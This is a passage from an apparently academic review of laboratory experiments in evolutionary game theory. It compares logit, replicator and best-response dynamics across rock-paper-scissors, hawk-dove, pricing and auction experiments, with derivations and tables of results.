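The display may partly explain why the projection dynamic fits so well. Each player saw a triangle coloured by payoff and could click anywhere in it. If every player moves their own mixture in the direction in which payoff rises fastest, at a speed proportional to the steepness, the group's average follows the projection equation exactly. The screen also made payoffs easy to follow and gave players nobody to copy, so the replicator equation's poor score is little evidence of how well it would fit groups in which people can see who is doing well.

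### A noise level at which Ua should not cycle

The best-fitting logit model is hard to reconcile with the persistent cycling in the data. Its noise level of 10 means λ = 0.1, but the logit equilibrium of Ua is unstable only when λ is above about 0.18. At λ = 0.1, a disturbance should shrink to roughly a fifth of its size with each cycle. Yet the groups that provided these data cycled throughout their sessions, with a rotation index of 0.94.

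Part of the explanation is that Wang and colleagues tested noise levels only at tenfold intervals. They tried λ = 1 and λ = 0.1 but nothing in between, so a value such as 0.2, at which Ua does cycle, might fit better than either. The measurements also omit movement towards or away from the equilibrium, which determines stability. Speed and rotation about the equilibrium don't capture this movement, so an inward and an outward spiral can receive the same score. Wang and colleagues write that all 15 dynamics spiral outwards in Ua, but the logit dynamic does not do so at noise levels of 10 or more.

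Differences between players or sessions could also lower the estimate. If some people respond sharply to payoffs and others barely respond, the average response is gradual, and a single λ fitted to it comes out low. Chance fluctuations can also keep a group of eight circling a stable equilibrium. So the score at noise 10 is evidence that responses to payoffs are noisy and gradual, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of λ.

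The ranking is less secure than its significance tests suggest. Wang and colleagues compared two dynamics by counting how often one scored higher across three patch sizes, two games and two measurements. The results for the three patch sizes come from the same recorded play, so they are not independent evidence. The replicator equation still fits poorly, with R² values very close to zero, but the order of the leading dynamics could easily change.

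### Attackers and defenders

The stability threshold of the logit dynamic is easy to derive in Stephenson's attacker-defender game. M denotes the strength of the conflict and C the coordination reward. An attacker who chooses target 1 earns M times the share of defenders on target 2 plus C times the share of attackers on target 1. A defender who chooses target 1 earns M times the share of attackers on target 1 plus C times the share of defenders on target 1.

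Let p and q be the amounts by which the shares of attackers and defenders on target 1 exceed one-half. Target 1 then pays attackers 2Cp − 2Mq more than target 2, and it pays defenders 2Cq + 2Mp more. With two strategies and a small payoff gap d, a logit player chooses the better one with probability of about 1/2 + d/(4η), where η is the noise level. Near the equilibrium the logit dynamic is therefore

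dp/dt = a[(C/2η − 1)p − (M/2η)q]

dq/dt = a[(M/2η)p + (C/2η − 1)q].

The eigenvalues are a(C/2η − 1 ± iM/2η), so play spirals outwards when η is below C/2. Coordination rewards (C) push play away from an even split, and noise (η) pulls it back. The conflict M sets the speed of rotation but has no effect on stability.

Stephenson ran six sessions with 120 people, two sessions for each strength of the reward. In each session, ten attackers and ten defenders played eight periods of 40 seconds, using a slider to divide their choice between the two targets. The estimated noise level of 0.599 is above the threshold of 0.1 for the weak reward and below the threshold of 1.2 for the strong one, so the logit dynamic predicts that play settles with the weak reward and cycles with the strong one. Distance in the table is the average distance from an even split on both sides.

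| Coordination reward | M, dollars per minute | C, dollars per minute | Threshold η | Predicted distance | Observed distance | Rotation index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.067 | 0.839 |
| Weak | 4.80 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.070 | 0.857 |
| Strong | 2.60 | 2.40 | 1.2 | 0.411 | 0.226 | 0.936 |

The distance was much larger with the strong reward, but the weak reward made no detectable difference (p = 0.54). The usual tests of evolutionary stability miss this pattern. However, each version had only two sessions, so the significance tests rely on counting every period as a separate observation.

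The similarity between the weak version and the version without a reward is poor evidence for logit over best response. The best-response dynamic predicts a limit cycle in the weak version, but its turning points are only C/√(C² + M²), or about 0.04, from equilibrium. Play was 0.067 from equilibrium even in the version where no cycle should last, so an experiment of this size could hardly detect a cycle that small.

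The replicator equation, which Stephenson did not test, also fits poorly only with the strong reward. Near the equilibrium, it predicts that the distance from equilibrium is multiplied by e^(2πC/M) per lap. This factor is 1.3 for the weak reward, which might be hard to see in 40 seconds, but about 330 for the strong reward. With the strong reward, play should therefore have gone almost directly to the edge, where the distance is at least 0.5.

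With the strong reward, the observed distance was 0.226. The best-response dynamic predicts a distance between 0.48 and 0.68, and logit predicts 0.411, which is closer but still about 80 per cent too high. By a rough calculation, logit would need a noise level of about 1.05 to produce a cycle of the observed size, well above the 0.599 that Stephenson estimated from individual switches, so one noise level does not explain both the switches and the size of the cycle.

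Play rotated consistently in all three versions, with attackers moving away from the defended target and defenders following them. This is consistent with the prediction that play settles in the versions with little or no reward, because the index counts turns in both a shrinking spiral and a lasting cycle. Fluctuations among the ten people on each side could also keep restarting the spiral.

### Switches to the worse-paying target

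Stephenson's subjects switched more often when the other target paid more, but they also frequently switched to the target that paid less. This violates sign preservation, the assumption in both the best-response and Smith dynamics that people switch only to strategies that pay more. At the fitted noise level, someone who revises when one target pays a dollar a minute more will pick the lower-paying target about one time in six. Under the best-response dynamic, that probability is zero for any payoff gap.

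Copying based on lucky or unlucky results cannot explain such switches here, as it could in other experiments, because players had nobody to copy. They also received the expected earnings from their mixture, so luck in matching did not affect what they saw.

Some of these switches may not be mistakes. The better target keeps changing as play rotates, so a person who responds a second late may move to the target that was better when they decided. Another may move early because they expect the payoffs to reverse. Stephenson classified switches by the payoffs when they occurred, and the logit dynamic treats late moves, early moves and errors all as noise. The result shows that players do not always respond correctly to current payoffs, but it does not show that they choose at random.

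### Price cycles

Sellers who compete on price face incentives like those in rock-paper-scissors. Undercutting rivals is profitable until prices are low, and then sellers do better by jumping to a high price and selling only to customers who don't shop around. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2021), in *An Experimental Investigation of Price Dispersion and Cycles*, studied 39 such markets, nearly all with six sellers. Simulated buyers saw one, two or three prices and bought at the lowest if it was 1.80 or less.

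In the unstable version, two-thirds of buyers saw one price and one-third saw two. With 100 buyers per seller, the most expensive seller gets 66.7 customers on average and the cheapest gets 133.3. The most expensive seller therefore earns 120 at a price of 1.80, and the cheapest earns the same at 0.90. In equilibrium, sellers randomize over the prices between these limits. In the stable version, 80 per cent of buyers saw one price, 10 per cent saw two and 10 per cent saw three. A seller with a mid-range price then gains more customers by becoming the cheapest than it loses by becoming the most expensive. As in S, winning raises the payoff by more than losing lowers it, which draws play toward the equilibrium under a broad class of learning rules.

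Cason and colleagues looked for cycles among thousands of possible price patterns by tracking the median price and the interquartile range (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentile prices). Undercutting lowers both. When some sellers then jump to high prices, the range widens and the median rises. This motion is clockwise on a graph with the median on the horizontal axis, so clockwise crossings count as positive in the rotation index here.

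The index was positive and significant in every treatment, ranging from 0.58 to 0.66 when sellers had full information. Cycles were larger in the unstable version. When prices could change instantly, their average amplitude was 0.145, compared with 0.087 in the stable version. But as in S, cycles persisted in the stable version, which should have settled. Simulations of the logit dynamic at λ = 4 cycle with the unstable parameters and converge with the stable ones, so the model again correctly predicts more cycling in the unstable version but does not predict the lasting cycles in the stable one. Cason and colleagues chose this λ for illustration and did not estimate it from the sellers' decisions.

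Some of these markets help show whether cycles depend on a display that points out the best choice, a question the rock-paper-scissors experiment left open. In eight markets the screen showed rivals' prices but not what other prices would earn. In another eight it showed neither. Cycles continued in both groups, though less consistently, and the swings were also smaller when sellers could not see rivals' prices. These sellers could not copy anyone or read the current best response off the screen, so they must have learned from their own profits. However, they had all first played four periods with the full display and could have remembered how the market worked.

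In nine markets the participants were business professionals, nearly half of whom had set prices at work. The cycles in these markets were less regular than those in the student markets, but not significantly different in size.

About 60 per cent of price changes were in the direction of the best response. The rest are not a clean test of sign preservation, because a seller who raises the price slightly without passing a rival keeps the same customers and earns more, even if the best response is to undercut. Copying alone describes these markets poorly. In most of them, the computer assigned starting prices from six values between 1.10 and 1.60, so sellers who only copied could never have jumped to 1.80.

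### All-pay auctions

In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays their bid, win or lose. In *Playing the field in all-pay auctions*, Stephenson and Brown (2020) let people adjust their bids continuously. Evolutionary models predict that play converges when two bidders compete for one prize and cycles when three compete for two. Stephenson and Brown found cycles in both auctions and more instability in the one with two prizes. As in the rock-paper-scissors and pricing experiments, the models correctly predicted which game would be less stable but did not predict the continued cycling in the other. Average bids were below the Nash equilibrium, whereas earlier experiments in rounds had generally found bids above it.

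*Adaptive Behavior in Continuous Time* (Stephenson 2017) reports an earlier all-pay experiment and fits models of copying and of noisy (logit) choice to bids made under two displays, one with local and one with global information. The logit model fitted better than the copying model, and both fitted better with global information. In a combined model, the logit and copying terms were both statistically significant, which suggests that logit choice did not account for everything that copying could explain.

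## Hawk-dove experiments: which equilibrium is reached

Hawk-dove has three equilibria, so the question is which one people reach. The games in the continuous-time cycle experiments mostly have a single equilibrium, and the main question there was whether play settles. With the payoffs introduced at the start (0, 15, 3 and 9), hawk earns 6 − 9s more than dove when a share s of a player's opponents are hawks, so the two strategies earn the same at s = 2/3.

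As explained earlier, both equations lead a single group to a mixture but can split two groups. If the two groups' hawk shares are x and y, the replicator equations are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(6 − 9y)  and  dy/dt = y(1 − y)(6 − 9x).

If the shares of hawks in both groups start near 2/3, any difference between them grows in proportion to e^(2t), while a shift of both groups in the same direction shrinks in proportion to e^(−2t). Play therefore reaches the mixture only if the two shares start exactly equal. Otherwise the group with more hawks ends up all hawks and the other all doves. The logit equation also splits the groups if people choose precisely enough, but it leaves a few hawks among the doves. Under both equations, the group that starts with more hawks always has more.

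### The same players under both protocols

Early experiments played in rounds showed little sign of the split. Oprea and colleagues report that in Daniel Friedman's 1996 experiment, two groups came within one player of a full split in only 14 per cent of cases, and stayed within two players of the mixed equilibrium in 81 per cent. Those games lasted 10 to 16 rounds, which may be too few for the split to emerge.

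Oprea and colleagues instead let people switch at any moment during periods of 120 seconds. They ran eight sessions of 20 periods each. Under one matching protocol, used in ten periods, each player faced everyone else in the session. Under the other, used in the remaining ten, each player faced only the members of the other half. Four sessions began with the first protocol and four with the second. The instructions described both, but players never learned which was in force and the screen gave no obvious clue, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how people responded to their earnings. The software chose everyone's first action at random, so each period began with about half the players as hawks.

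The table gives the researchers' estimates for the end of a period, with the replicator predictions in brackets. Efficiency is total earnings as a share of the most the players could have earned together. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is zero when everyone earns the same.

| Measure at 120 seconds | One group | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hawks overall | 69% (67%) | 58% (50%) |
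| Difference in hawk share between the halves | 23 points (21) | 60 points (100) |
| Efficiency | 55% (56%) | 77% (100%) |
| Gini coefficient | 0.04 (0) | 0.28 (0.33) |

The 21 points predicted for one group arise by chance, because two random halves of a small group rarely contain the same number of hawks.

With one group, the hawk share reached two-thirds within seconds and stayed close to it. This fits the replicator equation better than the logit equation, which always gives a share below two-thirds. When the same people were in two groups, one group moved toward hawk and the other toward dove, even though this split left half of them earning 3 while the others earned 15. The split was incomplete when the period ended, but the difference between the two groups' hawk shares was still growing by about 0.23 percentage points a second. At that rate, it would have taken roughly three more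 minutes to reach 100.

The more hawkish group came closer to its prediction, with about one player in six deviating, compared with one or two in six in the dovish group. Both equations can explain this. When everyone in one group plays hawk and everyone in the other plays dove, a player in the hawkish group loses 6 by switching to dove, while a player in the dovish group loses only 3 by switching to hawk. Under the replicator equation, the last doves therefore disappear from the hawkish group twice as fast as the last hawks disappear from the dovish group. Under the logit equation, players more often make the mistake that loses them less.

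The incentives also explain how often people chose the better-paying strategy. They chose it only about 60 per cent of the time with one group, where the two strategies soon paid nearly the same, but about 80 per cent of the time with two groups.

In the two-group periods, the overall hawk share first jumped to two-thirds or above and then fell. Oprea and colleagues suggest that the groups may have been fighting a vendetta that wore off. The replicator and logit equations account for much of the jump without a vendetta. When half of each group are hawks, playing hawk earns everyone 1.5 more than playing dove, so in both equations the two groups' hawk shares rise towards two-thirds before the groups diverge. The equations do not explain why the overall share overshot two-thirds or why the jump was sharper in later periods.

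The equations also did poorly at predicting which group would become the hawks. In 58 periods, the random start gave one group more hawks than the other and there was an earlier two-group period to compare with. A recount of the published results shows that the group with more hawks at the start finished as the more hawkish one in about 35 of these periods, or 60 per cent. The group that had been more hawkish at the end of the previous period was again more hawkish in 42, or 72 per cent. Each group kept the same members all session, so they could remember who had won, or one group may have contained more aggressive people. Neither equation includes memory of earlier periods or differences in temperament.

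The random start mattered when it put one group above two-thirds hawks and the other below. The previous period's hawkish group became hawkish again in 17 of 19 periods when it was the one that started above two-thirds, compared with 9 of 20 when the other group did. When both groups started on the same side of two-thirds, the previously hawkish group became hawkish again in 16 of 19 periods, and starting with slightly more hawks made no detectable difference.

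### Mixing the two protocols

Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, studied cases between the two protocols. Each player faced both groups at once, with weight κ on the other group and 1 − κ on their own. For a player in the first group, hawk earns 6 − 9[(1 − κ)x + κy] more than dove.

Suppose two-thirds of each group play hawk, and then the first group's share rises by a small amount z while the second group's falls by z. Hawk's advantage in the first group changes by 9(2κ − 1)z. If κ is below 1/2, this change is negative, so the first group's extra hawks switch back to dove. If κ is above 1/2, it is positive, and the two groups' hawk shares move further apart. The replicator equation therefore predicts two-thirds hawks in both groups up to κ = 1/2, and a sudden split between the groups above it.

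When κ is between 1/2 and 2/3, the split is partial. The first group becomes all hawks, but the second still contains some, because players in an all-dove group would gain by playing hawk against each other. The second group's predicted hawk share is (2 − 3κ)/(3 − 3κ), which falls from 1/3 at κ = 1/2 to 1/6 at κ = 0.6 and zero at κ = 2/3, beyond which the split is complete.

Benndorf and colleagues tested this with 144 people in six sessions, each with two groups of 12. Each session had one 210-second period at each of six values of κ, in varying order, and the software reshuffled the groups between periods. Players saw the number of hawks in each group over time, along with their own choices and income.

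Separation is the hawk share in the more hawkish group minus the share in the other, measured over the last 60 seconds. It was at most 0.13 for κ up to 0.4. At κ = 0.6, the groups split clearly in three sessions, with separations of 0.31, 0.37 and 0.65, and hardly at all in the other three. At κ = 0.8, separation was between 0.70 and 0.95 in five sessions and 0.45 in the sixth, where the groups experimented for a long time before diverging. At κ = 1, separation averaged 0.93. The increases from 0.4 to 0.6 and from 0.6 to 0.8 each had a p-value of 0.031, the lowest possible in this two-sided test with six sessions.

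These results support the predicted order of the treatments, but the transition is much more gradual than the replicator equation implies. The separation at κ = 1 is 0.93, far above the 0.60 that Oprea and colleagues estimated. Benndorf and colleagues gave their groups 90 seconds longer, which suggests that the earlier experiment ended before the split was complete.

### The direct comparison with logit

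Benndorf and Martinez-Martinez used the same data to compare the two equations where their predictions differ. For κ below 1/2, the replicator equation predicts a hawk share of 0.667, and the logit equation predicts a share between 0.5 and 0.667. The observed average was 0.583, and all six session averages fell between 0.551 and 0.597. At κ = 0.6, the replicator equation predicts a separation of 0.833, and the logit equation predicts a smaller one. The observed average was 0.293, ranging from 0.126 to 0.653.

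Third, the replicator equation predicts complete separation at both κ = 0.8 and κ = 1, whereas the logit equation predicts more separation at κ = 1 than at κ = 0.8. Observed separation was significantly greater at κ = 1 (p = 0.031, one-sided test).

All three results favour the logit equation, and none depends on a fitted λ. But λ is free to vary in these tests, so the results do not show that a single value can explain both the shortage of hawks and the pattern of splitting.

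### Can one precision fit both facts?

A short calculation, which neither paper makes, can check this. The first step is to find λ from the hawk share s alone. A mixture at rest requires ln[s/(1 − s)] = λ(6 − 9s), so a hawk share of 0.583 implies a λ of about 0.445.

The next step is to find out when this mixture breaks up. If the groups' shares move apart by a small z in each direction, hawk's advantage in the first group changes by 9(2κ − 1)z, as before. Logit choice responds by λs(1 − s) times that amount. The groups keep moving apart only if the response is larger than z itself, which means that

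9λs(1 − s)(2κ − 1) > 1.

At λ = 0.445, the left side is only 0.97 even when κ = 1. Players who chose imprecisely enough to produce a hawk share of 0.583 would therefore stay in the mixture in every treatment.

The pooled estimate by Benndorf and Martinez-Martinez, λ = 2.51, has the opposite problem. It predicts the break-up at κ = 0.596 and a separation of 0.28 at κ = 0.6, almost exactly the observed average. But it also predicts a hawk share of 0.641 in the mixture, well above the highest session average. The table also includes λ = 0.95, which fits play at κ = 1. Its last three columns give predictions calculated from the logit equation for large groups in a steady state.

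| Measure | Observed | λ = 0.445 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 2.51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk share, κ below 1/2 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.613 | 0.641 |
| Separation, κ = 0.6 | 0.293 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Separation, κ = 0.8 | 0.70 to 0.95 in five sessions, 0.45 in one | 0 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Separation, κ = 1 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

No column fits all four rows. Fitting each session separately does not help, because even the lowest estimate of λ, 0.85, implies more hawks than the average in any session. The high estimates mainly reflect how far the groups separated at κ = 0.6. In the third and sixth sessions, the groups separated by 0.37 and 0.65, which would require λ of about 2.6 and 3.3, close to the fitted values of 2.57 and 3.21.

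### Why the hawk share was low

Differences between players do not explain why play looks less precise in one group than in two, because they would produce the opposite pattern. Suppose 30 per cent of players choose at random and the rest respond precisely. In a single group, the random players contribute 15 percentage points of hawks, and the precise players keep the overall share at two-thirds by playing hawk about three-quarters of the time. With two groups, the precise players cannot compensate for the random ones, so about 15 per cent of the hawkish group would play dove. At κ = 1, however, the hawkish group had more than 99 per cent hawks in five of the six sessions.

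Risk aversion is an unlikely explanation for a shortage of hawks. Hawk's payoffs range more widely than dove's (0 to 15, compared with 3 to 9), but players earned an average over all their opponents, so they did not face a gamble on whom they would meet. Oprea and colleagues used the same payoffs, also with averaging, and found no shortage of hawks.

Slow convergence could also lower the hawk share, since play starts at about half hawks. But in the experiment by Oprea and colleagues, the share reached two-thirds within seconds, and the 0.583 comes from the end of a 210-second period. Slow convergence is a more plausible explanation for the incomplete split at κ = 0.6, where the replicator equation moves the groups away from the mixture at only a fifth of the rate at κ = 1. The logit equation at λ = 2.51 is slower still, because κ = 0.6 is only just past the break-up point. At that rate, a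 small separation would take about 25 times the average interval between one person's revisions to grow by a factor of e. If the groups were still moving apart when the period ended, the eventual separation would have been larger and would imply an even higher λ, which would worsen the conflict with the hawk share.

The payoff rule offers a simpler explanation. Under the experimenters' instructions, a player's own choice counts in the hawk share of their own group. Suppose κ = 0 and eight of the 12 players are hawks, the usual equilibrium share of two-thirds. Each hawk earns 15 − 15 × 8/12 = 5. A hawk who switches to dove leaves seven hawks and earns 9 − 6 × 7/12 = 5.5, so switching is better. With seven hawks, each dove earns 5.5 and would get only 5 as a hawk, while each hawk earns 6.25 and would get 6 as a dove. Nobody gains by switching, so seven hawks is an equilibrium, and its hawk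 share of 7/12, or 0.583, matches the observed average. Seven hawks in each group is also an equilibrium at κ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4.

In the experiment by Oprea and colleagues, each player faced only the other players, so the only equilibrium in a group of 12 had eight hawks. The observed share was close to that two-thirds. The two experiments therefore differ as one would expect if people noticed how their own switches changed their income. The match to three decimal places is partly luck, because 0.583 is an average over sessions and treatments that differ. Benndorf and Martinez-Martinez attribute the low share to noise, and there is probably some noise too. With λ = 2.51 and κ = 0, a logit model that allows for the effect of a player's own choice gives about 56 per cent hawks, within the range of the session averages.

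If this explanation is right, the shortage of hawks is not evidence for logit over replicator, and the value λ = 0.445 has no meaning. The incomplete separation at high κ is still evidence of noise, because a player's own choice has no effect on the payoff gap at κ = 1. Even there, some of the remaining hawk choices in the dovish group may not be errors, since Benndorf and colleagues suggest that some players kept choosing hawk on purpose, hoping to push play to the equilibrium in which their group would earn more. In some sessions at κ = 0.8, the lead did switch between the groups several times.

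### Forty-eight coupled games

Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) extended the approach to other two-strategy games and ran continuous-time experiments on 48 variants. The results largely confirmed the predictions of the coupled replicator equation, including that in some games one group mixes while the other plays a single strategy. Play ended further from the predicted rest point when the eigenvalues there were smaller in absolute value, which means that the rest point attracts play more weakly.

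This pattern fits both slow convergence and noisy choice. At a full split, the replicator eigenvalues have the same size as the payoffs players would lose by switching. With κ = 1 these losses are 6 in the hawkish group and 3 in the dovish group, and with κ = 0.8 they fall to 4.2 and 1.2. A smaller loss slows the last stage of convergence under the replicator equation and makes mistakes more common under the logit equation. Separating the two explanations would require longer periods, to see whether play eventually reaches the full split, as it would if convergence were only slow, or stays short of it because of noise.

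Noise also removes some detail from the replicator predictions. Martínez Martínez (2016), in *Three essays on equilibrium selection with coupled populations*, let the game within groups differ from the game between them. The replicator equation then produces up to 21 patterns of change as κ rises, but these merge into four families when choice is noisy.

### Judging strategies from a few trials

In both hawk-dove experiments, players could follow the whole group's behaviour on screen. People with less information might not split at all. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2021), in *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games*, analysed players who know only a small sample of past encounters. Arigapudi and Heller (2025), in *Stable mixing in Hawk–Dove Games under best experienced payoff dynamics*, show that two groups often end up mixing in a version where each player tries each strategy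 k times, each time against a new opponent, and keeps the one with the higher average payoff.

With the laboratory payoffs, a split between the groups can break down when k = 2. Suppose one group is nearly all hawks and the other nearly all doves, with a small share ε of hawks among the doves. A newcomer to the hawkish group tries hawk twice and dove twice. With probability about 2ε, one of the hawk trials meets a hawk. The two hawk trials then earn 15 in total, while the two dove trials earn 18, so the newcomer becomes a dove.

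Something similar happens in the dovish group. A newcomer there usually earns 0 from two hawk trials and 6 from two dove trials, and so chooses dove. But if one hawk trial meets a rare dove, hawk earns 15 and the newcomer chooses hawk. Before being replaced, each rare player in one group therefore leads about two newcomers in the other group to make the unusual choice. These choices become more common and the split breaks down. The equation for this case has a stable mixture with about 58 per cent hawks in both groups.

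With three trials of each strategy, one bad encounter is not enough to change the hawkish group. It reduces the total from the hawk trials to 30, still more than the 27 from the dove trials, so the split is stable again. The prediction therefore depends on how much experience people use, and also on the payoffs. In the laboratory game, two doves who meet earn 9 each, and a hawk who meets a dove earns 6 more than that, at the dove's expense. For games of this kind, a condition derived by Arigapudi and colleagues implies that two trials of each strategy break up the split only if the hawk's gain is more than a third of what a dove earns against another dove, and here it is two-thirds.

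In another version, players know the payoffs but observe only a sample of their opponents' choices. If everyone has the same sample size of at least two, the groups split from almost any starting point. If sample sizes vary, the mixture can be stable, even when only a small minority of players rely on small samples and the rest know the exact shares.

Sampling and logit choice both violate sign preservation, but their predictions for two groups differ. With these payoffs, two groups stay in a mixture under the logit equation only if λ is below about 0.46, which means people respond weakly to what they see. Under the sampling rule, everyone chooses the strategy with the best results in their sample, and the mixture can persist because the samples are small.

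The laboratory splits are compatible with the sampling account, because the displays made sampling unnecessary. Arigapudi and colleagues propose repeating the experiment with players who see only their own opponent's behaviour. In suitable versions of the game, they expect both groups to settle at the same mixture. Friedman's 1996 groups mostly stayed near a mixture, as sampling would predict, but they may not have had time to split in 10 to 16 rounds.

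## Games played in rounds with changing partners

Most laboratory games run in rounds in which all players choose at the same time. In most of the experiments below, the computer then pairs each player with a random opponent from the group. Patterns are harder to see than in continuous play, because payoffs depend partly on the luck of the pairing and because simultaneous moves allow the group's mix of strategies to change sharply between rounds. Xu and colleagues argue that this setting is nevertheless more realistic than continuous play, because animals and traders usually meet in pairs.

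### Whether groups settle

*A comparison of learning and replicator dynamics using experimental data* (Cheung and Friedman, 1998) is an early test of the replicator equation against belief learning. In belief learning, players predict their opponents' next choices from past ones and usually choose the best response to that prediction. If they choose by the logit rule, the logit equation approximates how the choices of a large group change over time. Cheung and Friedman fitted both models to data from 18 sessions with 8 to 16 players each. The sessions contained more than 100 runs of at least ten periods. Every game had two strategies and a single mixed equilibrium, and people played either within one group or between two.

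To give both models the same number of free parameters, Cheung and Friedman left differences between players and between treatments out of the belief model, although they knew these differences were highly significant. The simplified belief model still fitted better than the other model, narrowly in the one-group games and by a wide margin in the two-group games.

The difference in margins makes sense because the two models are easier to tell apart with two groups. With one group and two strategies, both move the state in the same direction and differ only in speed. With two groups, the replicator equation gives closed loops, while noisy best response gives inward spirals. The result is weaker evidence for the logit rule itself. Belief learners can draw on several past rounds, whereas the replicator equation uses only the current state, so memory could account for part of the advantage. The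 comparison also leaves out coordination games and games with dominated strategies, where the equations predict different long-run outcomes.

Friedman (1996), in *Equilibrium in evolutionary games*, reports 26 sessions in which groups typically moved to the equilibria that evolutionary models classify as stable. Bouchez and Friedman (2000), in *Equilibrium Convergence in Normal Form Games*, summarize these and later sessions, which comprise more than 300 runs of 10 to 16 periods each. They divided each run in half and counted a half as settled if the number of people choosing a strategy stayed, on average, within one player of its median (the tight standard) or within two (the loose standard). Over 70 per cent of second halves met the tight standard and over 98 per cent met the loose one.

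Games with a dominant strategy settled most reliably, with over 95 per cent of halves meeting the tight standard. In games like hawk-dove, which have one stable mixture, 55 per cent met the tight standard and 96 per cent the loose one. Meeting the loose standard is weak evidence of settling, because 12 people who each played hawk independently with probability 2/3 for five periods would meet it more than nine times in ten. They would meet the tight standard about 36 per cent of the time, so the observed 55 per cent is some evidence that groups settled. Bouchez and Friedman also saw that some players kept picking hawk while others kept picking dove, which makes the number of hawks steadier than it would be if everyone randomized.

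The two-group games gave early evidence of rotation. In the first session of a buyer-seller game, one run seemed to spiral outwards, another went twice around the equilibrium, and another seemed to spiral in. All three turned in the direction that both equations predict. In the remaining run, players met one random opponent per round instead of everyone in the other group, and play drifted only weakly towards the equilibrium. Ten periods are too few to show whether the loops would have closed, widened or died out. Across all the data, groups settled faster when players faced every possible opponent in each round, and when the screen showed the opposing group's past choices.

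Bouchez and Friedman also report a three-strategy extension of hawk-dove that has a stable equilibrium in which everyone plays the third strategy and an unstable one that mixes hawk and dove. As evolutionary models predict, no group settled at the unstable equilibrium. But groups met even the loose standard for settling at the stable one in only 8 of 46 half-runs, so the models were better at ruling out the unstable equilibrium than at predicting that groups would reach the stable one.

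Some of the exceptions concern myopia. In groups of about six or fewer, players more often gave up money now to raise the group's earnings, and perhaps their own later on. In coordination games, more groups reached the higher-payoff equilibrium when the gains from cooperation were larger, even where more starting points lead to the other equilibrium. Both the replicator and the logit equation leave out attempts to influence other people. This omission matters less for the constant-sum games discussed below, where one player's gain is always another's loss.

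### Whether stability matters

A more demanding test compares games that have the same equilibrium but differ in its stability, as Ua and S do. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009), in *Testing the TASP*, created two such games by adding a fourth strategy, called Dumb, to rock-paper-scissors. Dumb earns 90 against each of the other three and nothing against itself, and the others earn 20 against it. A loss among rock, paper and scissors earns nothing. A tie earns 90 and a win 120 in the unstable game, compared with 60 and 150 in the stable game. Both games have a single equilibrium, in which half the group plays Dumb and a sixth plays each of the others.

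At this equilibrium R(x*)B has eigenvalues 5 ± 17.3i and −10 in the unstable game, and −2.5 ± 21.7i and −10 in the stable one. The eigenvalue −10 corresponds to changes in the share of Dumb that leave the other three strategies in balance, which die out. The complex pair corresponds to rotation among rock, paper and scissors. In the unstable game this rotation widens, and under the best-response dynamic it ends in a Shapley triangle where nobody plays Dumb. Under the logit dynamic the equilibrium is unstable only for λ above about 0.17.

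The share of Dumb is therefore an indicator of instability that can be measured without tracking cycles. In some sessions, Cason and colleagues also paid 2.5 times as much per point, which in theory has the same effect as multiplying λ by 2.5. If play rests at the logit equilibrium, higher pay should bring the share of Dumb closer to one-half in both games. The logit dynamic makes the same prediction for the stable game, but for the unstable game it predicts that higher pay will lower the share of Dumb if λ is above 0.17.

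Twelve groups of 12 people played for 80 rounds, except for one group that stopped after 70 because of a tornado warning. After each round, players saw their opponent's choice and how all 12 people in their group had chosen. The logit equilibrium is the same in both games, and the last column of the table gives the λ at which its share of Dumb would equal the observed share.

| Game | Pay per point | Share choosing Dumb | λ implied by logit equilibrium |
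|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable | High | 26.3% | 0.007 |
| Unstable | Low | 36.8% | 0.11 |
| Stable | High | 37.8% | 0.12 |
| Stable | Low | 42.0% | 0.24 |

People chose Dumb least often in the unstable game with high pay, as the logit dynamic predicts. Logit equilibrium alone cannot explain this, because higher pay should have raised the implied λ, but it fell. The evidence is thin, though, because each treatment had only three sessions. In one-sided tests, the p-value is 0.050 for the difference between pay levels in the unstable game and 0.035 for the difference between the games at high pay. Dumb also became more common over time in every treatment, including those where it should have been disappearing. Its estimated long-run share in the unstable game with high pay is 22 per cent.

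Individual choices suggest that players were far less precise than instability requires. Cason and colleagues estimated an average precision, λ, between 0.010 and 0.067, depending on the learning model. At those values both games should settle at the same mixture, with at most about 34 per cent playing Dumb. The logit model therefore predicts the direction of the treatment difference only if players choose more precisely than they did in the experiment.

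Cason and colleagues did not count rotations, so the experiment cannot show directly whether cycles kept Dumb rare, but they asked players to predict their opponent's choice in every round. In three treatments, the changes in these predictions were 20 to 27 per cent smaller in the second half of the session than in the first. In the unstable game with high pay they were only 2 per cent smaller, as one would expect if play there kept changing.

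The same data also give the opposite result to Cheung and Friedman's comparison. Cason and colleagues fitted a general learning model that includes both belief learning and reinforcement, with one parameter for how much players learn from the payoffs that other strategies would have earned. Belief learning requires a value of one, but the best estimate was zero in all four treatments. Players therefore behaved as if they learned only from payoffs they had received, which is reinforcement, one of the two routes to the replicator equation. However, a habit of repeating one's last choice could produce the same estimate, because no payoff in these games is negative and so every choice reinforces itself. The model also updates only on the last opponent's choice, although players could see what the whole group had done.

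A larger experiment at the University of California, San Diego, had 30 sessions of ordinary rock-paper-scissors, each with 12 students playing 100 rounds. A loss was worth 0 points, a tie 1 point, and a win 1.1, 2 or 4 points, depending on the session. Players earned points against all 11 others in every round, so their scores did not depend on luck in pairing. After each round they saw their own payoff and either the number of people who had chosen each strategy or the group's average payoff.

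Playing each move a third of the time is an equilibrium at all three prizes, but it is unstable when a win pays only 1.1. If nearly everyone plays rock, rock earns about 1, paper about 1.1 and scissors almost nothing. Matching the most common move earns nearly as much as beating it, so players easily cluster on one move.

The experimenters measured distance from equilibrium as the number of people who would have to switch to give four rock, four paper and four scissors. If everyone chose at random, this distance would average 1.9, and 95 per cent of session averages would lie between 1.70 and 2.11. Nine of the ten sessions with the 1.1-point prize were above that range. Of the 20 sessions with larger prizes, 19 were within the range and one was below it. The result also held in the last 50 rounds and in rounds after a group had reached exactly four of each, so slow convergence does not explain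 it.

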